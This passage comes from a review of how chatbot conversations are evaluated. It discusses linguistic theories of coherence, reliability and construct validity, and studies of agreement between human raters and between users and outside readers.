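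That is at least roughly true in translation, but usually not in conversation. A helpful person who is asked about a meal might say yes, describe the menu or ask about allergies. Mehri and Eskenazi call this the one-to-many nature of dialogue. Evaluators can collect several references and count a match with any of them, which helps, but Mehri and Eskenazi consider it infeasible to cover all the possible good replies. In a live chat there is often no reference at all, because the traveller's next message depends on what the chatbot has just written, and no one could have prepared a reply to it in advance.

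## Why ratings and text measures may disagree

A person who rates a conversation has tried to understand it, while most of the measures above use only its words. Linguists have several accounts of this understanding, and each implies that listeners notice things that word counts miss. Separately, measurement theory, which psychologists developed for mental and educational tests, explains why even a measure that captures the right quality can correlate weakly with ratings when the ratings are noisy or hardly vary.

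### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge and beliefs that two people share and assume they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people add to it. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The process is complete when both believe the utterance has been understood well enough for their purposes. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers no. On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking the question until Barbara understood it.

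The evidence can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", but a relevant next turn is usually better. In a comic example of failure from Clark and Brennan, a woman asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. His reply is grammatical and responds to her wording, but any listener notices that he has misunderstood.

The theory therefore predicts that listeners notice whether each reply shows understanding of what came before. A program can count acknowledgements and requests for clarification, but a chatbot can write "I understand" and then answer the wrong question. A transcript also does not record what each speaker thinks the other knows. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that even experiments often fail to separate common ground from information that both people happen to have. To separate the two, an experiment must keep the information constant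 and vary only whether it is common.

Clark and Brennan also explain why good conversation can look badly formed. People in a conversation try to minimize their combined effort, so a speaker may start a rough sentence and let the other person finish it. A grammar checker would mark this down, though a listener may find it natural.

*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) shows how an evaluation can lose the common ground altogether. The paper examines LAPDOG, a system that gives a chatbot with an invented personality extra stories to draw on. LAPDOG's code had dropped some turns from the conversations used for training and testing, and assigned others to the wrong speaker. In one training conversation, "A little bit. I can get into Taylor Swift" no longer followed the question about country music that it answered. Reference-based metrics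 don't use the earlier turns, so they would give a perfect score to a reply that matched the reference even if the reference no longer made sense.

### Centering

Centering theory deals with local coherence. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein (1995), in *Centering*, compare two versions of a four-sentence story about John going to a music store to buy a piano. One keeps John as its subject and ends "He arrived just as the store was closing for the day." The other keeps switching between John and the store and ends "It was closing just as John arrived." Both have the same content, but Grosz and colleagues judge the first more coherent because the reader doesn't have to keep working out what the story is about.

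The theory ranks the things mentioned in each sentence, mainly by grammatical role, with the subject first, then objects, then the rest. The center of a sentence is the highest-ranked thing from the previous sentence that it mentions again. A text is easiest to follow when the center stays the same and keeps the top rank, harder when it stays the same but loses the top rank, and hardest when it keeps changing. Under the theory's pronoun rule, a sentence that uses a pronoun for anything from the previous sentence should use one for the center.

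Simple word counts do not capture the difference in coherence between the two stories, which have 40 and 38 words and the same type-token ratio of 0.68. A program that linked neighbouring sentences by their repeated nouns would rank the less coherent story higher. It would find two links in that story ("store" and "John") and one in the more coherent story ("store"), because the more coherent story replaces "John" with "he".

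As with the entity grid, a program that tracks centers must first work out what each pronoun refers to. It is less clear how well the theory fits chatbots. Grosz and colleagues cite experiments that support the pronoun rule, but at the time no psychological experiment had confirmed the preference for keeping the same center. Their examples have only one speaker. They expected the theory to apply to dialogue but left open how turn-taking affects it.

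### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he set out four groups of maxims for doing so. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more, quality means being truthful and having evidence, relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) illustrates breaches with replies to the question "What color is grass?" "I don't know" breaches quantity, "Grass is purple" breaches quality, "I like pizza" breaches relation, and "is green grass usually" breaches manner. A grammar checker might flag the last reply, and embeddings might help flag the one about pizza, but both could miss that "Grass is purple" is false, because it is grammatical and on topic.

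Listeners also use the maxims to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The question and the reply share no words, but a listener who assumes the reply is relevant will infer that the milk has run out and the speaker will buy some.

The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that a speaker may have to choose between giving too little information and saying something without enough evidence. "I don't know" is a poor answer to a question about grass but a good one from an airline chatbot that has no information about meals.

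Khayrallah and Sedoc turned part of the quantity maxim into a measure called relative utterance quantity (RUQ). Chatbots at the time often gave generic replies such as "I don't know". RUQ uses prompts and real replies from the chatbot's own training data. For each prompt, it compares the probability the model gives to the real reply with the probability it gives to "I don't know", after adjusting for length. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the real reply is more probable. A model that has learned its training data well should score close to 100%.

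The standard model scored 28.5%, so it ranked "I don't know" higher for 71.5% of the prompts. Better training settings raised the score to 95.3%. When Khayrallah and Sedoc filtered generic replies out of the training data, better settings raised the score from 37.9% to 89.2%.

Human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 changed much less. With the unfiltered data, better settings raised average coherence from 3.5 to 3.8 and interestingness from 2.6 to 2.7. With the filtered data, interestingness rose from 2.8 to 3.3, but coherence fell from 3.3 to 3.1. Khayrallah and Sedoc point out that other factors also affect these ratings and RUQ detects only some breaches of quantity. RUQ also measures the probabilities the model assigns to replies rather than the replies it gave, so it cannot be calculated from a transcript.

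Researchers have since asked language models to judge directly whether replies follow the maxims. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses one to give each reply a yes/no label for each of the four maxims, but it defines quality as whether a reply seems genuine and reliable, not whether it is true. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, almost always found a breach, while people found one far less often.

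### Alignment

Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* that a conversation succeeds when both people form matching mental models of the situation. They think this happens largely automatically. People tend to reuse words and sentence structures they have just heard, which helps their mental models match. For example, Garrod and Pickering (2004) report in *Why is conversation so easy?* that people were more likely to say "the sheep that is red" after hearing "the goat that is red" than after hearing "the door that is red".

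This theory is the easiest of the four to connect with word counts. It suggests that users will notice when a chatbot keeps calling something by a different name, and a program can measure shared words and similar style. But people can use the same words without having the same situation in mind. Pickering and Garrod discuss a game in which two players in separate rooms describe their positions in a maze. One player described the same position first as "two along from the bottom one up" and later as "two along, two up". The other player could have repeated either phrase exactly and still pictured the wrong place.

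The transcript of the maze conversation also looks disorganized. Only one of the first six turns contains a verb, though the players were cooperating in an orderly way. Players often developed their own shorthand, such as "right indicator" for a particular shape in the maze. According to Garrod and Pickering, people who overhear a conversation have trouble following it because its meaning depends on what the speakers have agreed between themselves. An outside reader could therefore find a conversation less coherent than the user did.

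In *Putting the interaction back into dialogue*, the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff argues that the theory leaves out actual interaction, including the practices people use to organize talking and understanding. If he is right, even a perfect measure of alignment would miss much of what makes a conversation work.

### Construct validity

Coherence is a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that establishing it takes a pattern of results. Their example is an imaginary test of how prone people are to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their friends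 think they are. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career plans, so the test is unlikely to be measuring ambition instead.

A measure of coherence should likewise correlate with coherence ratings, give worse scores when the turns are shuffled, and correlate less with ratings of other qualities. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested the last requirement on machine-written summaries that three experts had rated. When GPT-4 was told to judge coherence, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with their fluency ratings. The first correlation alone would have made GPT-4's score seem a fairly good measure of coherence.

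The experts' ratings had a similar problem. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's own coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating much the same thing as both coherence and relevance. If so, a program that measured only coherence would have disagreed with the experts' coherence ratings partly because it was more precise.

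### Noise, full marks and averages

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. Random error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of measure)

Suppose coherence and a linguistic measure have a true correlation of 0.7, the coherence ratings have a reliability of 0.4, and the measure has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The measure would seem to explain 18% of the variation in coherence when it explains 49%. With the same reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only 0.6.

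Repeating a word count on the same conversation gives the same result, so its reliability across repeated counts is 1. But evaluators usually want to know about a chatbot in general, and the count would be different in another conversation. Xiao and colleagues distinguish stability, which is reliability across repeated measurements, from consistency, which here means reliability across conversations, and a measure can have perfect stability but poor consistency.

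The formula applies only to random error. If all raters favour long replies, their ratings may be highly reliable, and a simple word count may correlate with their "coherence" ratings because of that shared preference rather than actual coherence.

Noise in human labels can also make a program look as good as a person. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared how people and Claude Sonnet 3, an older language model, labeled whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of examples, agreement (alpha) was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority human label and the model's majority label. On the 58% of examples where all the people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among the people but 0.83 for the model. On the examples that divided people most, it was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the model. The model seemed to match people overall only because people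 often disagreed with each other.

Correlation also requires scores to vary. If every chatbot gets 5 out of 5 for fluency, the ratings can't rise or fall with anything, and the formula for Pearson's correlation divides by zero. Smaller reductions in variation can also lower the correlation. In the example above, 40% of the variation in ratings was real and 60% was error. Suppose the chatbots become more alike, and the real variation falls to a quarter of its previous level while the error stays the same. The reliability of the ratings is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, and the observed correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.25, even if nothing else has changed.

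In Khayrallah and Sedoc's study, the two chatbots trained on unfiltered data scored 4.8 for fluency and human replies scored 4.9, which left almost no differences for a measure to predict. RUQ had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with METEOR, a reference-based metric, across all the models they trained, but only 0.6 among the top 20. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings falls almost to zero when the systems have very similar scores.

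Averaging reduces random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n comparable ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of ten has 4 / 4.6 = 0.87. With ten raters, the observed correlation in the first example would rise from 0.42 to 0.62.

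The same formula applies to averages over conversations. Suppose that only 5% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between chatbots, and the rest comes from things like the topic, the user and the rater. The rating of one conversation then has a reliability of 0.05 as evidence of which chatbot is better, but the average rating of 100 conversations has a reliability of 5 / 5.95 = 0.84. Suppose the same is true of a linguistic measure, that the chatbots' true averages for ratings and measure correlate at 0.9, and that the other influences on the two are unrelated. The correlation would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 across single conversations and 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.76 across the chatbots' 100-conversation averages. The measure would rank the chatbots fairly well but be almost useless for finding the conversations that went badly.

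The correlation between a text measure and ratings can have opposite signs across chatbots and within a single chatbot. For example, better chatbots might write longer replies on average, while users of each chatbot prefer its shorter ones. A good correlation across chatbots also doesn't guarantee that people will prefer a chatbot with a slightly better score. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that improvements of the size researchers commonly report may not reliably predict which system people would prefer.

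### Ratings as the standard

Researchers usually test an automatic measure by how well it correlates with human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) found that researchers had initially validated most metrics this way, though later studies often found inconsistent correlations or none. The argument for using ratings as the standard is that chatbots are for people, and a conversation that everyone finds unnatural is not natural just because its vocabulary has the right range.

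The opposing view is that ratings are fallible measurements too. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that human judgements are not necessarily reliable, and that a low correlation may mean that people and the metric are assessing different aspects of quality. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of programs that correct writing, reports that one metric, the I-measure, first had a weak negative correlation with human ratings and then a good one, and that later work considered it the best single metric. One explanation the survey gives is that people often disagree about how grammatical a sentence is.

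Cronbach and Meehl argue that a standard may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and ask why this should be better evidence than the patient's behaviour in a drawing test. They also note that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers later became the standard because observers agreed on the readings, the readings were regularly related to other quantities such as gas pressure, and physicists developed a theory that explained them.

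Linguistic measures easily meet the first of these conditions but fall well short of the other two. No theory explains why a particular MTLD score or degree of similarity between turns should make a conversation good, so these measures don't warrant the trust we place in a thermometer.

How far ratings should be trusted depends on the quality being rated. Naturalness is partly a matter of how people react, so the average view of suitable raters is close to being the standard, even though any one rater can be careless. Elangovan and colleagues make a similar point about readability, where raters may disagree because readers really differ. In that case there is no single true score, and the formula for correcting a noisy correlation is no longer meaningful. However, raters can misapply the rules of grammar or miss a contradiction in the transcript, so for these qualities it makes sense to check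 the raters as well as the program.

A low correlation cannot show whether the ratings, the measure or the definition of the quality is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl recommend also comparing groups that ought to differ. For example, an evaluator could insert a contradiction into half of 100 coherent transcripts. If only the ratings or only the measure fell for the altered transcripts, the other would be failing to detect the contradictions.

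## How reliably people rate conversations

Published figures for agreement between raters range from about zero to nearly perfect. Agreement depends partly on which quality is being rated, but it also depends heavily on the rating format, who the raters are, and whether their ratings are averaged.

### Four ways to rate the same conversations

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compares rating formats most fully. Forty-six students held 400 typed conversations with four open-domain chatbots, 100 with each, and rated every conversation afterwards. The conversations averaged about 30 turns. Paid workers from an annotation company, who had not taken part in the conversations, then judged the transcripts in four formats with a total of 40 labels.

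| Format | What the worker does | Labels | Median minutes per dialogue | Chatbot pairs told apart (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-dialogue Likert | Rates the conversation from 1 to 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Turn Likert | Rates each chatbot turn from 1 to 5 | 8 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two conversations | 8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour labels (ABC-Eval) | Marks whether each chatbot turn shows a behaviour | 16 | 15.2 (final selection) | 3.3 |

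The last column is an average over the labels in each format. The four chatbots make six pairs, and a label distinguished a pair if the difference between the two chatbots was significant at the 5% level.

The first three formats share eight labels: consistency, relevance, grammaticality, emotional understanding, engagingness, informativeness, proactivity and overall quality. Consistency and relevance are parts of coherence, and grammaticality is close to fluency, but none of the eight covers naturalness. The behaviour labels are narrower and cover things such as the chatbot contradicting itself, ignoring the user or showing a lack of empathy.

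To measure agreement, a second worker judged 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs. Most behaviour labels had a higher alpha than most labels in the other formats. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, gives figures for two of those other formats. The workers' whole-dialogue ratings had an alpha of 0.36 for consistency, 0.30 for relevance, 0.29 for overall quality and 0.13 for grammaticality. Their pairwise choices had a higher alpha on all four, at 0.51, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.22 respectively.

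Even so, pairwise choices were the worst at telling chatbots apart. Whole-dialogue ratings of grammaticality separated three of the six pairs of chatbots despite low agreement between raters (an alpha of 0.13), probably because each chatbot's score was an average over 32 conversations. On average, the behaviour labels were no more sensitive than Likert ratings of individual turns, but they were better for some qualities. The label for self-contradiction separated five pairs, while Likert ratings of consistency separated only two, whether raters scored turns or whole dialogues. For relevance, Likert ratings of turns did slightly better than the behaviour labels.

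Finch and colleagues also tested how well each label predicted the students' own ratings of overall quality. The behaviour labels were generally better predictors than the corresponding ratings, and pairwise choices were the worst. Emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and breaches of common sense mattered a lot to the students, while displays of factual knowledge mattered little. Most of the useful behaviour labels added information that the others lacked. The whole-dialogue ratings overlapped more, which suggests that workers' ratings of different qualities partly reflected the same general impression.

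The behaviour labels probably did better for several reasons. To rate consistency from 1 to 5, a worker must decide what counts as inconsistent, remember the instances and choose how severely to mark them down. With a behaviour label, the worker only has to decide whether a turn contradicts an earlier one.

The workers also had few labels to think about at once. Alpha was 0.18 in a first pilot, where raters worked with four to nine labels at a time, and 0.49 in a second, where they worked with one to four. The second group was better educated, but alpha also rose among just the raters with graduate-level education, from 0.39 to 0.50. Each pilot covered no more than six conversations, so these figures are rough.

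Training may have helped too. Before starting a behaviour task, workers practised on three specially written conversations and saw an explanation of each mistake they made. Those who made too many mistakes on the third could not continue. Finch and colleagues describe this training as part of the behaviour-label method, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the yes/no format.

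They still favour whole-dialogue Likert ratings for overall quality, since no behaviour label covers quality as a whole. Likert ratings are also cheaper. At $20 an hour, one set for all 400 conversations would cost about $370, compared with about $2,020 for the final selection of behaviour labels. They recommend adding behaviour labels to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

### Rare faults and newer chatbots

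Finch and colleagues chose their four chatbots in October 2021, and all are long outdated. About 15% to 20% of the chatbots' turns went against common sense, and around 5% contained a contradiction or needless repetition. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with current models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) reuses the behaviour labels, but on 108 of the same conversations.

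The closest follow-up is *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025). It used language models to play the users in conversations with eight chatbots based on newer language models, though these are no longer current either. Trained linguists then marked which of eight problems, most of them adapted from the behaviour labels, occurred in each of 600 conversations. Where two linguists judged the same conversation, they agreed in over 89% of cases on average. Agreement was above 95% for factual errors and unsafe content but just over 74% for repetition. This suggests yes/no labels remain usable with newer chatbots. However, the linguists labelled whole conversations instead of turns, and the study did not compare formats.

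Raw percentages are also hard to interpret when a fault is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 3 of 100 turns as contradictory, but never the same ones. They agree on 94 turns, yet kappa is −0.03, because two people who marked 3% of turns at random would also agree about 94% of the time. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, uses an alternative called Gwet's AC1 because its labels are unbalanced. With two possible labels and two raters, AC1 takes chance agreement to be

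2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the average share of turns marked "yes". In the example this is only 0.06, and AC1 is 0.94. Both figures are correct by their own definitions. The raters agree that the chatbot seldom contradicts itself, but they haven't agreed on a single contradiction. For current chatbots, which make fewer obvious mistakes, evaluators would do well to report how often raters agree on the faulty turns in particular.

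### Near-zero agreement in a French study

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) found almost no agreement on the three qualities discussed here. For *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System for Clinical Training*, they built a chatbot that plays a patient so that medical students can practise for a clinical exam. They recorded 240 practice consultations in which students played both doctor and patient, and had language models generate 792 more. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, served as an LLM judge, scoring the dialogues against written criteria.

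To check the judge, six people without medical training rated only 12 dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5, with two raters per dialogue.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation between raters | Approximate 95% interval | Pearson correlation with the judge | Spearman correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.131 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.134 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
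| Coherence | −0.040 | −0.6 to 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

A negative intraclass correlation means that two ratings of the same dialogue differed slightly more than ratings of different dialogues. The intervals in the table come from a standard calculation for 12 items with two ratings each, which assumes roughly normal scores. They are so wide that the true figures could be zero or moderate, though probably not high. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, a guide to such statistics, recommends judging reliability by the interval rather than the single figure. It also says that the usual labels, such as "poor" for values below 0.5, assume at least 30 varied items and three raters.

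The coherence results are also hard to reconcile. Random error weakens correlations, so the average of two raters' scores would need a reliability of at least 0.58 to correlate at 0.76 with even a perfect judge, and each rater's scores would need a reliability of about 0.41. The study's estimate is −0.04. Either the raters agreed better than that estimate suggests, or the 0.76 is partly luck. The lower Spearman correlation points to luck, because it suggests that one or two extreme dialogues raised the Pearson correlation.

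Agreement might also really have been low, for three reasons. Bonzi and colleagues define fluency as both smoothness and grammatical correctness, so raters could disagree about a speaker who was hesitant but grammatical. The recorded dialogues were transcripts of speech, with pauses and repetitions that one rater might find natural and another clumsy. And if most of the 12 dialogues were about equally good, even careful raters would have had few real differences to agree on.

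The raters also guessed whether each dialogue was recorded or generated. They were right 14 times out of 24, and random guessing would do at least that well about 27% of the time. The judge gave the recorded dialogues an average of 3.2 for naturalness, below the averages for three of the four language models that generated dialogues. Bonzi and colleagues suggest that it may score the style of machine-written text higher than the untidiness of real speech.

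The judge did better with a checklist of things the doctor should do, such as asking about allergies. On 67 recorded consultations, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.41 with those of human evaluators. The correlation was 0.85 for exam scenarios that involved only a patient and no documents to interpret. These figures compare a program with people, so they do not show how well two people would agree. But they fit the ABC-Eval study, where specific yes/no questions produced more consistent answers than broad ratings.

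### Where agreement is better

Other studies of emotional or personal conversation found much higher agreement, so subjectivity alone cannot explain the French result. In *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, raters compared replies by people and language models to the same conversations. Each comparison had 15 raters, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.67.

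Pairwise choices do not always work so well. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence, three raters reached kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on a yes/no judgement but only −0.02 to 0.23 on pairwise choices. The same people made both kinds of judgement, so a difference in skill can't explain the gap. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people who judged which of two dialogues was more satisfying agreed 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Without ties, agreement rose to 65% and kappa to 0.30. Raters agree more easily when one option is clearly better, and some of the variation between studies probably comes from how different the options were. Five raters may also seldom be unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five agreed on about a quarter of items.

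The highest reliability figures are for average ratings of whole chatbots. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran the same evaluation twice, with about 250 online workers each time. Each worker chatted with several chatbots and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements about each one. The first run's averages for ten chatbots, each based on 101 to 114 conversations, correlated at 0.97 with the second run's. The correlation was 0.96 for fluency and 0.90 for consistency, but only 0.65 for "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot", the statement closest to naturalness.

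This shows that people can rank chatbots repeatably even when they choose their own topics, but it is much weaker evidence that they would agree on a single conversation. The ten chatbots also ranged from an old, simple design to much stronger ones, which made them easier to rank than ten similar current models would be. The fluency statement covered whether the chatbot's English was both "fluent and natural", so its high correlation reflects naturalness as well as fluency.

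### What changes the ratings

Ji and colleagues succeeded partly because they removed careless workers. Along with the real chatbots, each worker unknowingly talked to one that gave random, garbled replies. The researchers excluded anyone who did not rate it significantly lower than the others, which removed about 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The ratings of two workers with the same set of chatbots most often correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 among those who passed, but the correlations were close to random among those who failed. Ji and colleagues also adjusted for harsh and lenient raters by rescaling each worker's scores to the same average and spread.

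The evidence that training improves agreement is weaker. In a third pilot for ABC-Eval, alpha was 0.43 among all four raters and 0.45 among those who had passed the training, a negligible difference in such a small test. Training did help identify unsuitable workers. Many workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for online tasks, failed it, while the annotation company's workers did well enough to complete the study. The company's workers had a record of good work but also earned twice as much, so it is unclear why they did better.

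In their follow-up, Finch and colleagues compared ratings of the ABC-Eval conversations by four groups: the students who had held them, other students, the annotation company's workers and three chatbot developers. Any two groups often disagreed about a particular conversation, and their alpha rarely exceeded 0.5. They agreed more about how much one chatbot differed from another, especially in Likert ratings, except that the developers saw larger differences than the other groups did. With only three developers, this could be a matter of personal taste, but Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think. For consistency, the other students and the company's workers, who had only read the transcripts, gave the most similar results.

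The wording of the question may matter as well. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) tested 13 questions on pairs of conversations in which one speaker was a person and the other a weak chatbot. When raters were asked which speaker was more boring, 70% gave the most common answer, compared with 87% when they were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to say which was more interesting. For three ways of asking who seemed more human, agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. But each question had only about 20 answers about a single pair of conversations, so a gap of 17 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Li and colleagues then kept the wording with the highest agreement, which favours wordings that scored high by chance. Their test is better evidence for trying out questions in advance than for any particular wording.

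There is stronger evidence that the format can change how large a difference appears. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared BlenderBot3B with three chatbots they expected to be worse. The table shows how often raters judged that BlenderBot3B seemed more human.

| BlenderBot3B compared with | Choice between replies at each turn | Choice between whole conversations | Yes/no label for each turn | Likert rating of the conversation |
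|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot with shorter replies | 79% | 77% | 52% | 59% |
| A much smaller chatbot | 54% | 61% | 52% | 66% |
| A version without special training on dialogue | 93% | 54% | 62% | 73% |

In the last comparison, BlenderBot3B seems either far more human or barely more human, depending on the format. Part of the gap comes from how Smith and colleagues scored the two turn-by-turn formats. They counted results by conversation, so a narrow lead in a conversation became a full win. Without this step, the 93% would be 84%, which is still far above 54%.

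They suggest that people in the middle of a conversation easily notice a reply that makes no sense, while people who read two finished conversations may overlook it. They also suggest that raters notice differences in length more when they see replies side by side. If people prefer longer replies, a pairwise test of naturalness may partly measure length.

Timing also affected ratings. Ratings of single chatbots varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to test all four at the same time. Ratings of later turns were more closely related to the final score than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests people gave more weight to what they had read last. A chatbot that contradicts itself near the end of a conversation may therefore score lower than one that does so near the beginning, although a program that counts contradictions would score them the same.

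Letting workers choose the topic or assigning one made little difference to the ranking of chatbots. Workers chose their own topics in the first run. Ji and colleagues assigned the topics in a further run, and the chatbots' overall averages from the two runs correlated at 0.98.

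## Ratings by the user and ratings by an outside reader

Most of the ratings described so far came from people who had only read the conversations. Many researchers call such ratings "objective" and use them when the users are no longer available or never gave a rating. An outside rating can substitute for the user's only if the two are correlated across conversations.

In *Ouvia* (2026), a test of speech translation, participants gave 1,358 usability ratings of their own conversations, and outside raters gave 380 ratings of conversations they had not taken part in. After adjustment for differences such as translation quality, the two averages differed by 0.009, which is far too little to distinguish from zero. Outside raters could therefore replace people who had dropped out of the study without shifting its averages, but the two groups could still have disagreed about which conversations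 went well.

### Who judges similarity of style

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer a chatbot that talks the way they do, and whether it matters if the user or an outside reader judges the similarity. Online workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, both older models. In half of the conversations, the worker described an emotional experience and the chatbot tried to respond with empathy. In the other half, the worker asked about a set topic, such as the piano, and the chatbot drew on Wikipedia to answer. The researchers told the chatbot to match the user's way of speaking, told it to differ, or gave it no instructions about style.

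Users then rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the dialogue and how similar the chatbot's speaking style was to their own. Three outside readers answered the same questions about 50 of the emotional dialogues and 46 of the knowledge dialogues. The researchers told them to rate as if they were the user and averaged their scores. The sample was spread evenly over the five levels of user-rated similarity, so the readers saw dialogues that users had rated very differently.

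| Ratings compared (Spearman correlation) | Emotional dialogues | Knowledge dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| User's similarity and user's preference | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Readers' similarity and user's preference | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Readers' similarity and user's similarity | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Readers' preference and user's preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Readers' consistency and user's preference | 0.17 | 0.47 |

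Only the user's own rating of similarity clearly correlated with preference. (For the knowledge dialogues in the second row, the paper's text gives 0.28 instead of 0.19, but its table lists 0.28 for a different pair of ratings.) With about 50 dialogues of each kind, the correlations in the second row have wide uncertainty ranges, roughly −0.4 to 0.1 and −0.1 to 0.5. A modest correlation is possible in the knowledge dialogues, but probably not one as strong as 0.67.

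In one emotional dialogue, a user talked about preparing their taxes, and the chatbot replied, "Ah, taxes! Something unexpected came up, huh?" The user rated the similarity of style 2, while the readers rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user started out formal, found the chatbot too casual and then adapted to it, so the later messages looked alike to the readers. In another emotional dialogue, about a surprise birthday party, the user gave a 5 and the readers gave 2, 2 and 4. The user may have responded to the shared enthusiasm, and the readers to differences in formality. These explanations are plausible but are guesses based on the transcripts.

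Numaya and colleagues conclude that users and readers capture different aspects of style. However, the readers hardly agreed with each other either, with an alpha for similarity of −0.07 in the emotional dialogues and 0.09 in the knowledge dialogues. If readers shared a view of style that differed from the users', they should have agreed among themselves. When one rater has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect underlying relation would then produce a correlation of no more than 0.48. The study therefore shows that three readers could not replace the user, but not whether a more reliable panel would have done better.

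The strong correlation among the users' own ratings should also be treated with some caution, because the same person gave both ratings on the same form and may have marked everything higher after enjoying the conversation. Users' preference correlated just as strongly with their ratings of empathy (0.74) and engagingness (0.80). The results of the style instructions are another reason for caution. In the emotional dialogues, GPT-4o averaged 3.59 for similarity when instructed to match the user's style and 3.60 when instructed to differ. Either it failed to follow the instructions, or users' sense of similarity depended largely on something other than style. In the knowledge dialogues, the instruction to match produced higher averages than the instruction to differ, but only by 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama.

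In the knowledge dialogues, the readers best predicted users' preference by answering a question about content, whether the chatbot was consistent. These ratings were better predictors than the readers' attempts to judge preference directly.

### Eighteen questions and one impression

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) examined how well outside readers agree and whether they can tell one quality from another. A conversational recommender is a chatbot that suggests things such as films after asking what the user likes. The team took 200 conversations from a well-known collection in which one person recommends films to another, and recruited 124 online workers to rate them from the perspective of the person looking for a film. Each worker rated ten conversations on 18 qualities, from 1 to 5. One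 of the ten was deliberately poor, and the team removed workers who didn't notice, failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. That left 117 workers and 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

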